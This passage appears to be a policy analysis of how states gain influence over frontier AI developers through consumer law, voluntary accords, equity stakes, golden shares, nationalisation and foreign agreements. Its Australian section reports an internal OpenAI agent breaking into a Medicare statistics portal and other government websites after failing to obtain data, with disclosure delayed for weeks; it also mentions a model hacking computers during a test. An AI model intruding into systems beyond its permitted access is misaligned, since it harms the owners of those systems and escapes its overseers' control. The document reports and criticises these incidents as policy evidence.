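A government can also apply laws that predate frontier models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, opened an inquiry into AI companies in 2026. Its founding statute dates from 1914 and now bans unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. The agency can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents without first accusing anyone of breaking the law.

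The ban on deception is well suited to policing AI companies because they make so many public claims about safety. If a developer falsely told customers that outside experts had checked a model, the FTC could act without a new law and without deciding how safe the model was. A case about the model's conduct, such as breaking into another company's computers during a test, would be harder because that conduct does not clearly meet the definition of an unfair practice. The agency must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

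Penalties under older law also come slowly. The FTC generally cannot fine a business for a first deceptive or unfair practice under its main statute. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the business violates it. An inquiry can end without a case, but it may still influence developers while it is open, since they have to preserve records and consider how their safety claims would look in court.

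### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains. Each company promised four layers of control:

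1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The Accord's first layer covers training, where the EU's powers are in doubt, and the promise to prevent hacking directly addresses the summer's incidents. If the companies carry out the Accord fully, it could therefore deal with some dangers earlier than the AI Act can. It also took effect without years of legislation.

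The government's gain is harder to identify. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the text, in which the companies commit to the controls "regardless of whether this is required". Taken literally, this means they would have adopted the controls anyway, so by Dahl's test the state had no influence. But companies like to present concessions as their own idea, and some of the six may have signed to avoid being the only one to refuse the president.

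The 3 December meeting produced better evidence because it set deadlines that outsiders can check. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards. According to CNA, the companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that January date, so a company whose committee met later would not strictly have broken its commitment.

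The Accord does not define how independent an auditor must be, and each company chooses its own auditor. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed this problem. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 proposed state-approved private bodies that would certify models. Without a standard for independence, a signatory could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that depends on it for other business.

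### If a signatory misses a date

The White House has announced no penalty for a company that has no external auditor on 1 January, and nothing in the Accord lets a customer or competitor sue. The first consequence for any of the six companies would be embarrassment, if the lapse became public. Each has agreed to announce its process for internal controls, but the White House statement does not mention publishing the auditor's name or findings.

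The administration's AI task force would probably be responsible for noticing if a developer's audit was late. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* connects the December meeting with this task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, and officials with that goal may hesitate to punish a leading American developer for the delay.

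The Commerce Department could still take a harder line on the company's next model, and the Pentagon could prefer a rival. Such threats might work, as the Fable 5 episode suggests, but officials would be free to threaten one company and excuse another for the same delay. Penalties could also come from existing statutes, though not from the Accord itself. The FTC could bring a deception case if the company had told customers that an auditor was in place, and California could sue if the company had written the promise into its safety framework under SB 53.

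### Objections to binding rules

The most common objection to binding laws is that they cannot keep up with AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years later. The White House took about nine weeks to go from a signed accord to agreed dates. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, replies that the Act can keep pace because its rules cover a model's whole life cycle. General duties and a code of practice do let officials respond to new dangers without a new law. Yet months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission was still deciding whether to open proceedings. Some of that delay comes from giving a company a fair hearing, which Anthropic did not get before the June directive.

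Critics also doubt that regulators know enough to judge frontier models. The Commission has a scientific panel of 60 experts, has appointed a lead scientific adviser and can hire others for particular evaluations. Advisers cannot replace a large permanent staff, and a regulator that has a model's weights will learn little without enough people to study them. But voluntary testing is short of staff too, since CAISI has a budget of only $10 million. A statute at least lets officials require developers to answer questions and fine them for misleading answers.

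A strict law may also drive companies away. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The AI Act's fines could give companies another reason to leave because they depend on worldwide turnover. A company that earned 2 per cent of its revenue in Europe could face a fine larger than its annual European sales. Its withdrawal would protect Europeans from some risks, but it would also deprive them of the product and leave the Commission with almost no influence over how the company builds its models.

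Leaving the EU market would be expensive for the largest developers. A company with a turnover of $47 billion that made a fifth of its sales in the EU would give up $9.4 billion a year to avoid a possible fine of $1.41 billion. It would be more likely to stay and ask Washington for help. Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. The Commission therefore has to consider how the US government might retaliate as well as what the two companies might do.

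## Equity stakes, public projects and nationalisation

A state can influence an AI developer by becoming one of its owners, who decide whatever the law leaves open. In 2025 the US government took a stake of almost 10% in the chip maker Intel and a special share in US Steel, and in 2026 American politicians and executives began to discuss public stakes in AI developers.

A state's decision-making power as an owner depends more on the rights attached to its holding than on the holding's size. This table lists forms of state ownership from weakest to strongest.

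| Form of ownership | Seeing | Using | Directing training | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive minority stake | What any shareholder sees | Only as a customer | No | No |
| Special share with a board seat (China) | What the state's director learns | Only as a customer | One voice on the board | One voice on the board |
| Golden share | What the state's director learns, if it has one | Only as a customer | No | If the listed vetoes cover it |
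| State laboratory run by a contractor | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the contract and budget | Yes |
| Public-private project | Yes | Yes | The leading government, after consulting its partners | The leading government |
| Nationalised company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Intel: shares without a say

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to give the Commerce Department shares, and a right to buy more, in return for $8.87 billion. Intel (2025) told investors that $5.7 billion of this was an early payment of government funding already agreed. The other $3.2 billion came from an earlier award to Intel under Secure Enclave, another federal programme. Trump said the country "paid nothing for these shares", which is fair only in the sense that the government had already promised Intel the money.

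The US government's 10% stake in Intel gives it almost no control over the company. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) quotes Intel's statement that the holding is passive and brings no board seat, governance rights or information rights. The government also promised to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. Trump, however, claimed that the United States "fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL", according to eNCA's *Trump, Intel announce deal giving US a 10% stake in chipmaker*.

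That promise strengthens Intel's managers. The government's 9.9 per cent automatically counts against any proposal that the board opposes. If every shareholder votes and the proposal needs more than half of the votes, its supporters need about 55.5 per cent of the remaining shares instead of 50. TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* reports Intel's warning that the holding "reduces the voting and other governance rights of stockholders".

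The government gave up some rights over Intel to become a shareholder. BetaNews reports that the deal removed the claw-back and profit-sharing terms attached to Intel's earlier grants. A claw-back puts pressure on a recipient because the funder can reclaim its money if the recipient breaks the conditions. In its place, the government got a five-year right to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share if the company's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other firms, falls below 51 per cent. If Intel's shares were trading at $30, the government would gain $10 on each share at the other shareholders' expense. This discourages Intel from selling the foundry but doesn't forbid it.

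Trump influenced Intel in August 2025 before the government held shares in it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that earlier that month he had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The two men then met, and Trump told Tan that Intel should hand over 10 per cent of the company. Intel is unlikely to have offered this unprompted. The stake resulted from Trump's influence and added little to it.

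The stake might still affect other companies. Some analysts wondered whether firms that wanted the president's favour would order more chips from Intel. If they did, the state would have gained influence over Intel's customers but not over Intel itself.

### Proposals for shares in AI developers

By June 2026, White House officials had been discussing a public shareholding with Sam Altman for more than a year, according to CNBC reporting cited in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI would donate shares to the government, which would use them to finance an investment fund. In April, the company had described a similar "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI and could pay its returns to American households.

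On 5 June Trump told reporters that the public could become a partner of AI companies and that "it would be a beautiful thing". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. In early July Altman was suggesting that all the leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds a 5 per cent stake, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

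Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator, proposed taking ten times as much through a one-time 50 per cent tax on the top AI companies, payable in shares. Trump said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on economics. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026). Trump was still considering stakes on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026).

The two proposals would give a government different kinds of influence. With 5 per cent of the votes, it would need other shareholders' support to win anything, while with exactly half it could block any resolution that needs a majority and pass its own with the support of one small shareholder. This assumes that the shares carry votes, and the Intel deal shows that a government may agree to give up control of its votes.

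Altman's offer is poor evidence of state influence, because he was asking the state to accept the shares. Giving away 5 per cent could benefit OpenAI if it made the government less inclined to tax, break up or restrain the company. The gift would also put OpenAI at less of a competitive disadvantage if every rival had to give the same. Other developers may have felt less free than OpenAI. NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies* suggests that they would find it hard to oppose the president in public if he pursued the idea seriously.

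### Dividends without influence

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. The government could sell the shares or collect dividends without needing a say in how the company trained or released its models.

Axios also points out that the government would then have a financial reason to help the companies grow. This could weaken the influence it already has. Suppose officials wanted to stop the release of a dangerous model, as they did with Fable 5, and the order cut the company's value by a tenth. The government would lose $6 billion on its 2 per cent stake. If it had promised households a dividend, voters would share the loss and might blame the officials who gave the order. A finance ministry might decide that safety was worth the money, but it would have another reason to hesitate.

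A state that wants only a share of a company's profits can tax them without owning a stake. The Trump administration has also made Nvidia and AMD, another chip designer, agree to pay it a percentage of their revenue from AI chips sold in China.

Shares bring risks that taxes do not. The US government lost roughly $10 billion on its rescue of the car maker General Motors. Fortune (2026) objects that most frontier developers are burning tens of billions of dollars a year, so that a public stake in them would be "a bailout in a blazer". This criticism applies more to shares the government buys than to shares it is given, since donated shares cost taxpayers nothing at first. But once the government held shares and households expected payments, it would find it harder to let a failing developer go bankrupt.

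### US Steel: a veto that worked

The US government has no claim on US Steel's profits, yet it has changed the company's conduct. Its golden share dates from June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel. President Biden had blocked the purchase on national security grounds, and Trump allowed it on conditions. The Harvard Law Review comment *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* describes the share as the first of its kind for the US government. It lasts indefinitely and lets the government appoint one independent director and veto certain decisions:

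- cutting Nippon Steel's promised investment of $11 billion
- moving the headquarters
- transferring jobs abroad
- buying competing businesses
- closing or idling existing plants.

In September 2025 US Steel announced that it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, where 800 people stood to lose their jobs. The administration vetoed the closure, and the company complied. This is unusually clear evidence of influence, because US Steel had already said publicly what it would otherwise do.

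A golden share in an AI developer could work the same way, giving the government a veto over publishing model weights, transferring them abroad or selling the company. Officials could block any of these without relying on a broad reading of export law. But the veto would not let them make the developer train a model differently, just as the veto over Granite City cannot make the steelworks efficient.

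The comment defends golden shares as more flexible than fixed rules, because the company can argue its case each time and the government can decide not to object. That flexibility looks less attractive because a share in OpenAI like the one in US Steel would let one politician decide, case by case, which models the public may use. S&P Global reports that US Steel's charter requires the written consent of Trump or his nominee while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at other times. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the share himself. He gave the consent rights to one Commerce Department official and the board seat to another.

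The legal route would also be hard to repeat. The government obtained the golden share through its power to review foreign takeovers, and courts cannot review the president's finding that such a deal threatens national security. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so unless a foreign buyer appeared, the government would need their agreement or a new law to get a similar share.

China uses small shareholdings more routinely. In 2021 a company backed by state funds bought 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and a developer of AI models, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The other two can outvote that director, so the seat mainly provides early information and a chance to object. It is hard to tell how much influence the stake adds, because Chinese officials can already license, censor and punish the company. A 1 per cent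 stake would probably give the government much less influence in a country where companies can take it to court.

### A state laboratory with a hired manager

A state can own a facility and hire an outside organisation to run it. The US Department of Energy owns Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its atomic bombs, but an outside organisation has always run it. The University of California did so alone until 2006, when a consortium of the university and several companies took over after a competition. Most of the staff changed employers, while the government kept the buildings, the machines and the weapon designs.

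In an AI laboratory of this type, the state would own the computers and the weights, so it would hold the residual control rights. It could replace a contractor that refused an instruction and keep the model, but it would still need the contractor's scientists to understand the model.

The arrangement suits nuclear weapons partly because nobody may sell them commercially. A leading frontier developer can sell its models, so it would have little reason to run a state laboratory for a management fee, and even less to send its best people there. The state could recruit its own staff instead, but it would start behind the companies it wanted to match.

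### An allied public-private project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States lead a project with allies such as Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and bring in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI as partners. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which a private company led the work, allied governments shared the cost, and each government's access depended on its contribution. Belfield admits that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending.

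The project would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on funding, partners and a site, and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build one large computing cluster and train a frontier model on it, with risk assessments and tests throughout. Users reach the model over the internet, or licensed bodies in each country receive the weights.
3. If the pilot succeeds, the partners pay for a larger cluster and a new model, and repeat the decision every year or two.
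4. Chip makers sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project. Private developers join it or work on smaller models.
5. The project shares evidence about its training runs with rival states, as nuclear powers do under arms control treaties.

The fourth phase matters most for control. Companies outside the project could legally train a frontier model but could not get enough chips to do it. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

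Belfield ranks this project against a purely private and a purely national one on seven criteria, with 1 as the best score.

| Criterion | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These judgements are his own contribution to a debate, and they are in tension. He ranks the allied project as hardest to misuse because several parties take part, yet he expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting the others. The partners' real protection would be their ability to leave. A threat to leave would be serious coming from the Netherlands, whose companies make chip-making machines, or Taiwan, whose companies make the chips. But Taiwan's threat is weaker than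 it looks, because Taiwan relies on American protection against China.

One of his main arguments is also weaker now. In 2024 he expected a leading cluster to eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so that even the richest companies would be "betting the company" and might welcome public money. Four companies now plan to spend up to $740 billion in a single year without public money. The arguments from security and legitimacy don't depend on cost, but the companies have less reason to join than he assumed.

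### Safety rules for a single government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a more extreme case, in which the US government has put all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people in every kind of thinking, into one project under its direct control. She asks how the government could then limit the dangers, but doesn't say whether it should centralize the work.

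Her project has a board of civilian technical experts, to which Congress gives binding powers. At four points the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going further is acceptably safe:

- before pre-training begins
- after pre-training
- before staff start to use the model internally
- before the model gets access to further systems, data or computing power.

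The work continues only if a supermajority of the board agrees. The third checkpoint would come before the months of internal use that the White House's 30-day review does not cover.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run. A designated colleague who had no contact with the model would carry out the instruction, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. The person requesting the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the idea partly from Toyota, where any production-line worker can pull a cord to stop the line. She recognises that a saboteur could abuse the power, and relies on the need for senior approval to keep such stoppages short.

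The design also separates people whose interests might conflict. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe and a different one would manage it. An audit team would look for failures in the safety work. A separate office would follow China's progress, because people building AGI might exaggerate a rival's lead to justify going faster. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress. The remaining features are a project on how to verify international agreements, and limits on how far AI systems may speed up the research. She reasons that if AI made the research thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to check it.

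Much depends on whether the board could refuse a president who wanted the model quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse takes her appointment rules from two nuclear safety bodies, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closer parallel because it sets binding policy, while the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only make recommendations. A technical official without such legal protection may not last long, as with CAISI's director, who held the post for four days in 2026.

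### Nationalisation, outright and by degrees

The US government could also take over an existing developer, though Belfield considers this very unlikely. At market prices the leading companies would cost trillions of dollars, and an attempt to take them for less would meet fierce legal and political resistance. It would also frighten investors, since technology firms make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A president could not easily do it without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it.

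Some people in the industry take the possibility of nationalisation more seriously. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, warned other executives in June 2026 that those who wanted to nationalise the frontier developers had momentum. He was urging the executives to resist, so he had a reason to make the danger sound close.

A government might get a similar result by building up control through many partial measures, none of which transfers ownership. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis called this "soft nationalization" in a 2024 report of that title on how the US government would come to control AI developers.

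Hastings-Woodhouse describes one way the president could do this with the Defense Production Act, by making companies accept government contracts and then directing the supply of chips towards the government's project. Other developers would still exist but could not get enough computing power to train frontier models. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as a way for the government to have its orders filled first. His own plan would reach much the same end through the sale of chips.

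By the end of 2026 the US government had used several partial measures against frontier developers, including a licence requirement, an exclusion from military work and a staged release, but it had not combined them into a system. Different departments applied them, and their actions sometimes conflicted. The NSA, for example, reportedly used a model from a company that the Pentagon had banned. Soft nationalisation would require someone to coordinate these powers for a common purpose, and the companies would still make any decisions that officials had not prohibited.

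### What public ownership could achieve

Public ownership would change whom a developer works for. A private company gains from releasing a model early and doesn't bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. A state project would not need to make a profit, and if it were the only one in the country, it could set a single threshold for pausing without the risk of a less careful domestic competitor overtaking it. States also compete, however, which weakens this argument. Belfield expects a national project to face pressure to move fast for national advantage, and officials might find losing to China harder to accept than a company would find losing to a rival.

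The security argument is stronger. Belfield cites a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which level 5 means protection against the most capable states. In 2024 no AI company had reached level 3, which would stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A government can vet staff in ways that would be illegal for a private employer acting alone, for instance by excluding non-citizens. But it could also require private companies to meet the higher levels and help them do so. Secrecy has also failed before, when Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed its work to the Soviet Union.

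Ownership would also let the state take part in training, which no access agreement or contract is known to allow for the models that companies sell to everyone. The board in Hastings-Woodhouse's design could block a model from internal use, but it could judge a safety case only as well as the science allowed. She concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and that few people understand both AI and auditing. Ownership would have some value because officials could stop a training run they didn't understand, but it would not give them the knowledge to fix the model.

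### What it could cost

Many researchers might leave rather than work on a state project. Belfield writes that strict security would mean cramped, windowless rooms, no personal phones, questions about their finances, drug use and sexual preferences, and having to get permission to travel to conferences. Much of their pay also now comes in shares, which a state project could not offer. Supporters can answer that if the project had all the best chips, researchers who wanted to work on frontier models would have nowhere else to go. That is true within the alliance, but not for foreign researchers who could go home. The argument also assumes that people would still do their best work if they felt trapped.

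The work would probably slow down as well. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this acceptable and likely necessary, since her rules would delay AGI until scientists could show that it was safe. Anyone who thinks China would use the delay to take the lead will see the delay as the main argument against the project. Belfield hopes to avoid a choice between safety and keeping the lead, because the United States and its allies together control the supply of advanced chips and would have time to spare. They do control the supply, but the size of the lead it gives them is uncertain.

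Political misuse is a more serious worry. Sacks argues that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of government and companies, and that America could beat China and still end up with Chinese-style surveillance of its own citizens. He doesn't oppose every use of state power over developers, since he accepted the order against Fable 5. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon supports his concern. Anthropic could refuse to allow mass surveillance of Americans because it was a separate company with its own lawyers. If it had been nationalised, the government would have instructed its managers to allow the surveillance, and the public might never have heard of the instruction.

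Defenders of public ownership reply that courts, Congress and inspectors can restrain a state project, whereas only customers and shareholders restrain a company from day to day. They also point out that a government can already buy from a developer that does not question how its systems are used. Both replies have some force, but the secrecy needed to keep a state project secure would make it hard for courts and legislators to examine. During the Second World War, the government hid the Manhattan Project's spending from Congress and even from the vice president.

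The same problem arises if the state behaves well at first. Belfield observes that power is already concentrated, since only four or five companies and their partners can work at the frontier, and that his project might reduce four efforts to one. Four rival companies can at least expose one another's mistakes and offer a dissenting engineer another job. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the scope of her design, although her list of emergencies includes a coup by people inside the project. She suggests responding to a coup with an emergency shutdown or military intervention, which would help only if the plotters did not already control the army.

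## States without a leading AI developer of their own

Britain, Australia and France can't nationalise OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies are subject to American law and keep their model weights largely out of foreign governments' reach. A foreign government can still regulate what they sell on its territory, buy their models, invite them to build data centres, or fund a domestic rival. But if the US government orders an American developer to stop supplying foreigners, none of these measures will keep that developer's models running abroad.

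As long as Washington doesn't interfere, a foreign state can use a model about as freely as the US government can, but it has less power to stop one. It can ban sales at home, but an AI agent on an American server can still reach the country's computers over the internet. It also has almost no say in how models are trained.

### Britain offers testing skill in return for access

The United Kingdom has tried to make itself useful to developers. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. However, the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think its access has been under threat.

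Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has signed memoranda with three AI developers. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), Anthropic and UK AISI will continue their joint research on what AI systems can do and how secure they are. OpenAI promised less, as DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists activities that the partnership "may include", such as a new programme for sharing technical information. Google went furthest by offering UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which lasts 36 months.

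All three are voluntary and not legally binding. Google's promise does not specify how early the access comes, whether it includes versions without safeguards, or over whom the institute has priority. Google could hand over a model the day before release and still claim to have kept its promise. The memorandum also rules out any advantage or disadvantage for Google in bids for government contracts, so Britain has given up, at least on paper, one of the few rewards it could offer.

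Britain has limited authority over Google DeepMind, even though it is based in London. British law covers the offices and staff there, but the company's American parent, Google LLC, decides what happens to the models and is the party to the memorandum.

Unenforceable memoranda can still be useful, and UK AISI was able to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models in July 2026. But both companies already allowed outside testing, so the memoranda may have changed little.

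British legislators want access to AI models to depend on more than developers' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of legal powers to access models, and to stop them, among ten gaps in British safeguards. The Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the proposed remedy, a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and block a model's deployment. The separation is sensible, because developers may show less to a tester that can also punish them. But most of the training the regulator would want to pause takes place outside Britain.

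### The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages:

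- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion during a review of past agent activity.
- At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- On 11 September, staff noticed the email during a daily check.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline.
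- On 19 September, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 24 September that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government's own handling added nine days, but OpenAI had already waited four weeks after recording the breach. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman during those four weeks, about a week before OpenAI's email about the breach arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

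A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney in October. He admitted that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner, but said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for similar cases in Australia and found none.

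OpenAI has not been punished and is not expected to be. Federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. On 10 November the government instead announced new rules that would require frontier developers that want to operate in Australia to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluations and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would impose penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement did not include a draft law or a start date, or define which companies the rules would cover. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

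The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider a crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the proposed offence would cover developers that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The offence could suit cases like the Medicare breach better than a licensing rule, because the harm happened in Australia even though the agent was not an Australian product. Australia would probably still need American help to bring a foreign executive to trial.

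Australia's cybersecurity agencies want to go further and have frontier developers train models in the country, to gain "access and influence". OpenAI and Anthropic say that this would require changes to copyright law, so Australian writers and artists might be worse off. The parliamentary committee later recommended that agencies get early access to models trained in Australia. A host state has the most bargaining power before and during a training run, when the developer needs its electricity and permits. Afterwards, the developer can copy the weights elsewhere. Local training would not guarantee continued access to the models either, since the US directive of June 2026 applied to foreign users wherever they were.

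### France's agreement with Mistral

France has its own developer, Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. Mistral trains large models and publishes the weights of many of them, though its best models have generally trailed the leading American ones. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the company that sets the terms for later orders. The agreement gives the armed forces, the ministry's departments and several affiliated research bodies access to Mistral's models, software and services on infrastructure under French control.

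These terms secure the French military's access to Mistral's models. Running the models on French infrastructure makes them hard to switch off from abroad, and the army can keep using an old version if relations with the company worsen. But the ministry has not announced any power to veto Mistral's releases or influence how it trains the models it sells to everyone. On those two points, France has obtained roughly what the Pentagon obtains from its suppliers.

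France's limited control over Mistral comes from its position as the company's home government. It can pass laws that bind the whole company and can review foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies. The US government has no comparable authority over Mistral, but it has some over the American-designed chips Mistral relies on.

### The June shutdown seen from abroad

The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made no exception for allies, and most foreign organisations waited longer than American ones for Mythos 5 to return. Allied governments had little influence on the terms of the models' return, which were a matter for Anthropic and Washington. European leaders met Dario Amodei and other executives at the G7 summit in Evian that month. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, they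 did not discuss the directive and the meeting settled nothing.

Around the same time, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission had also just proposed measures to build up European computing infrastructure and open-source tools. Plans this large take more than a few days to prepare, so the shutdown can't have been their main cause, but it gave their supporters a strong example. Australia was slower to draw a similar lesson, but its committee's final report, summarised in Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), records evidence that export controls can cut off access to AI even when a close ally imposes them.

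Hurel sees the directive as part of the "securitisation" of AI. In security studies, this term means treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may decide how to handle it outside ordinary politics. She accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but she objects to secret criteria and expects three consequences.

Each developer and each government sets its own rules on who may examine or use a model. The EU's code of practice, for example, requires "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether they have seen enough, and a customer refused access has no common standard to appeal to.

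Countries can be excluded from new models when Washington gets access first and can decide who else may have them. Hurel expects excluded countries to turn to national models or to models with published weights, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. Restrictions meant to protect an American lead could therefore help China win customers.

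Hurel uses "capture" to mean that a government can get developers to do what it wants. Without a shared standard, each company negotiates alone, and one that has just been labelled a supply-chain risk is in a weak position to refuse a "voluntary" request. The record partly supports her. Anthropic made several commitments before Fable 5 returned, but it never gave up its two restrictions on military use.

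She proposes that governments and developers agree on published levels of access, common criteria for reviews, and limits on how long access lasts. She concedes that standards take time and suggests starting with minimum rules on disclosure. This would make favouritism easier to spot, but it would not stop a US government from overriding the standard in what it considered an emergency, which is the risk that worries allies most.

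### Bargaining together

Countries with small markets could get more from developers by acting together. Suppose complying with a testing rule would cost a developer $2 billion a year, and four allied countries each bring it $1 billion a year in profit. If only one country adopted the rule, the developer would do better to leave that country. If all four adopted it and accepted the same test, the developer would stay, because leaving would cost it $4 billion and save only $2 billion. But if each country insisted on its own $2 billion test, complying would cost $8 billion, and the developer would do better to leave all four. Acting together therefore depends on countries trusting one another's testers.

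Australia's committee suggested that developers training abroad could satisfy Australian requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the use of UK AISI's expertise. He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027.

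The G20 is an awkward place for allies to pool their bargaining power, since the United States and China are both members. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026), and the summit where the compact is due to be signed is not until November 2027. A smaller group that didn't need US consent could move faster.

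Each ally also has a reason to make its own deal first. In April 2026, Australia signed a memorandum with Anthropic that covers technical exchanges and, like Britain's memorandums, has no legal effect (Australian Government, 2026). A country that hopes for a data centre or early access may hesitate to join others in threatening the company offering it.

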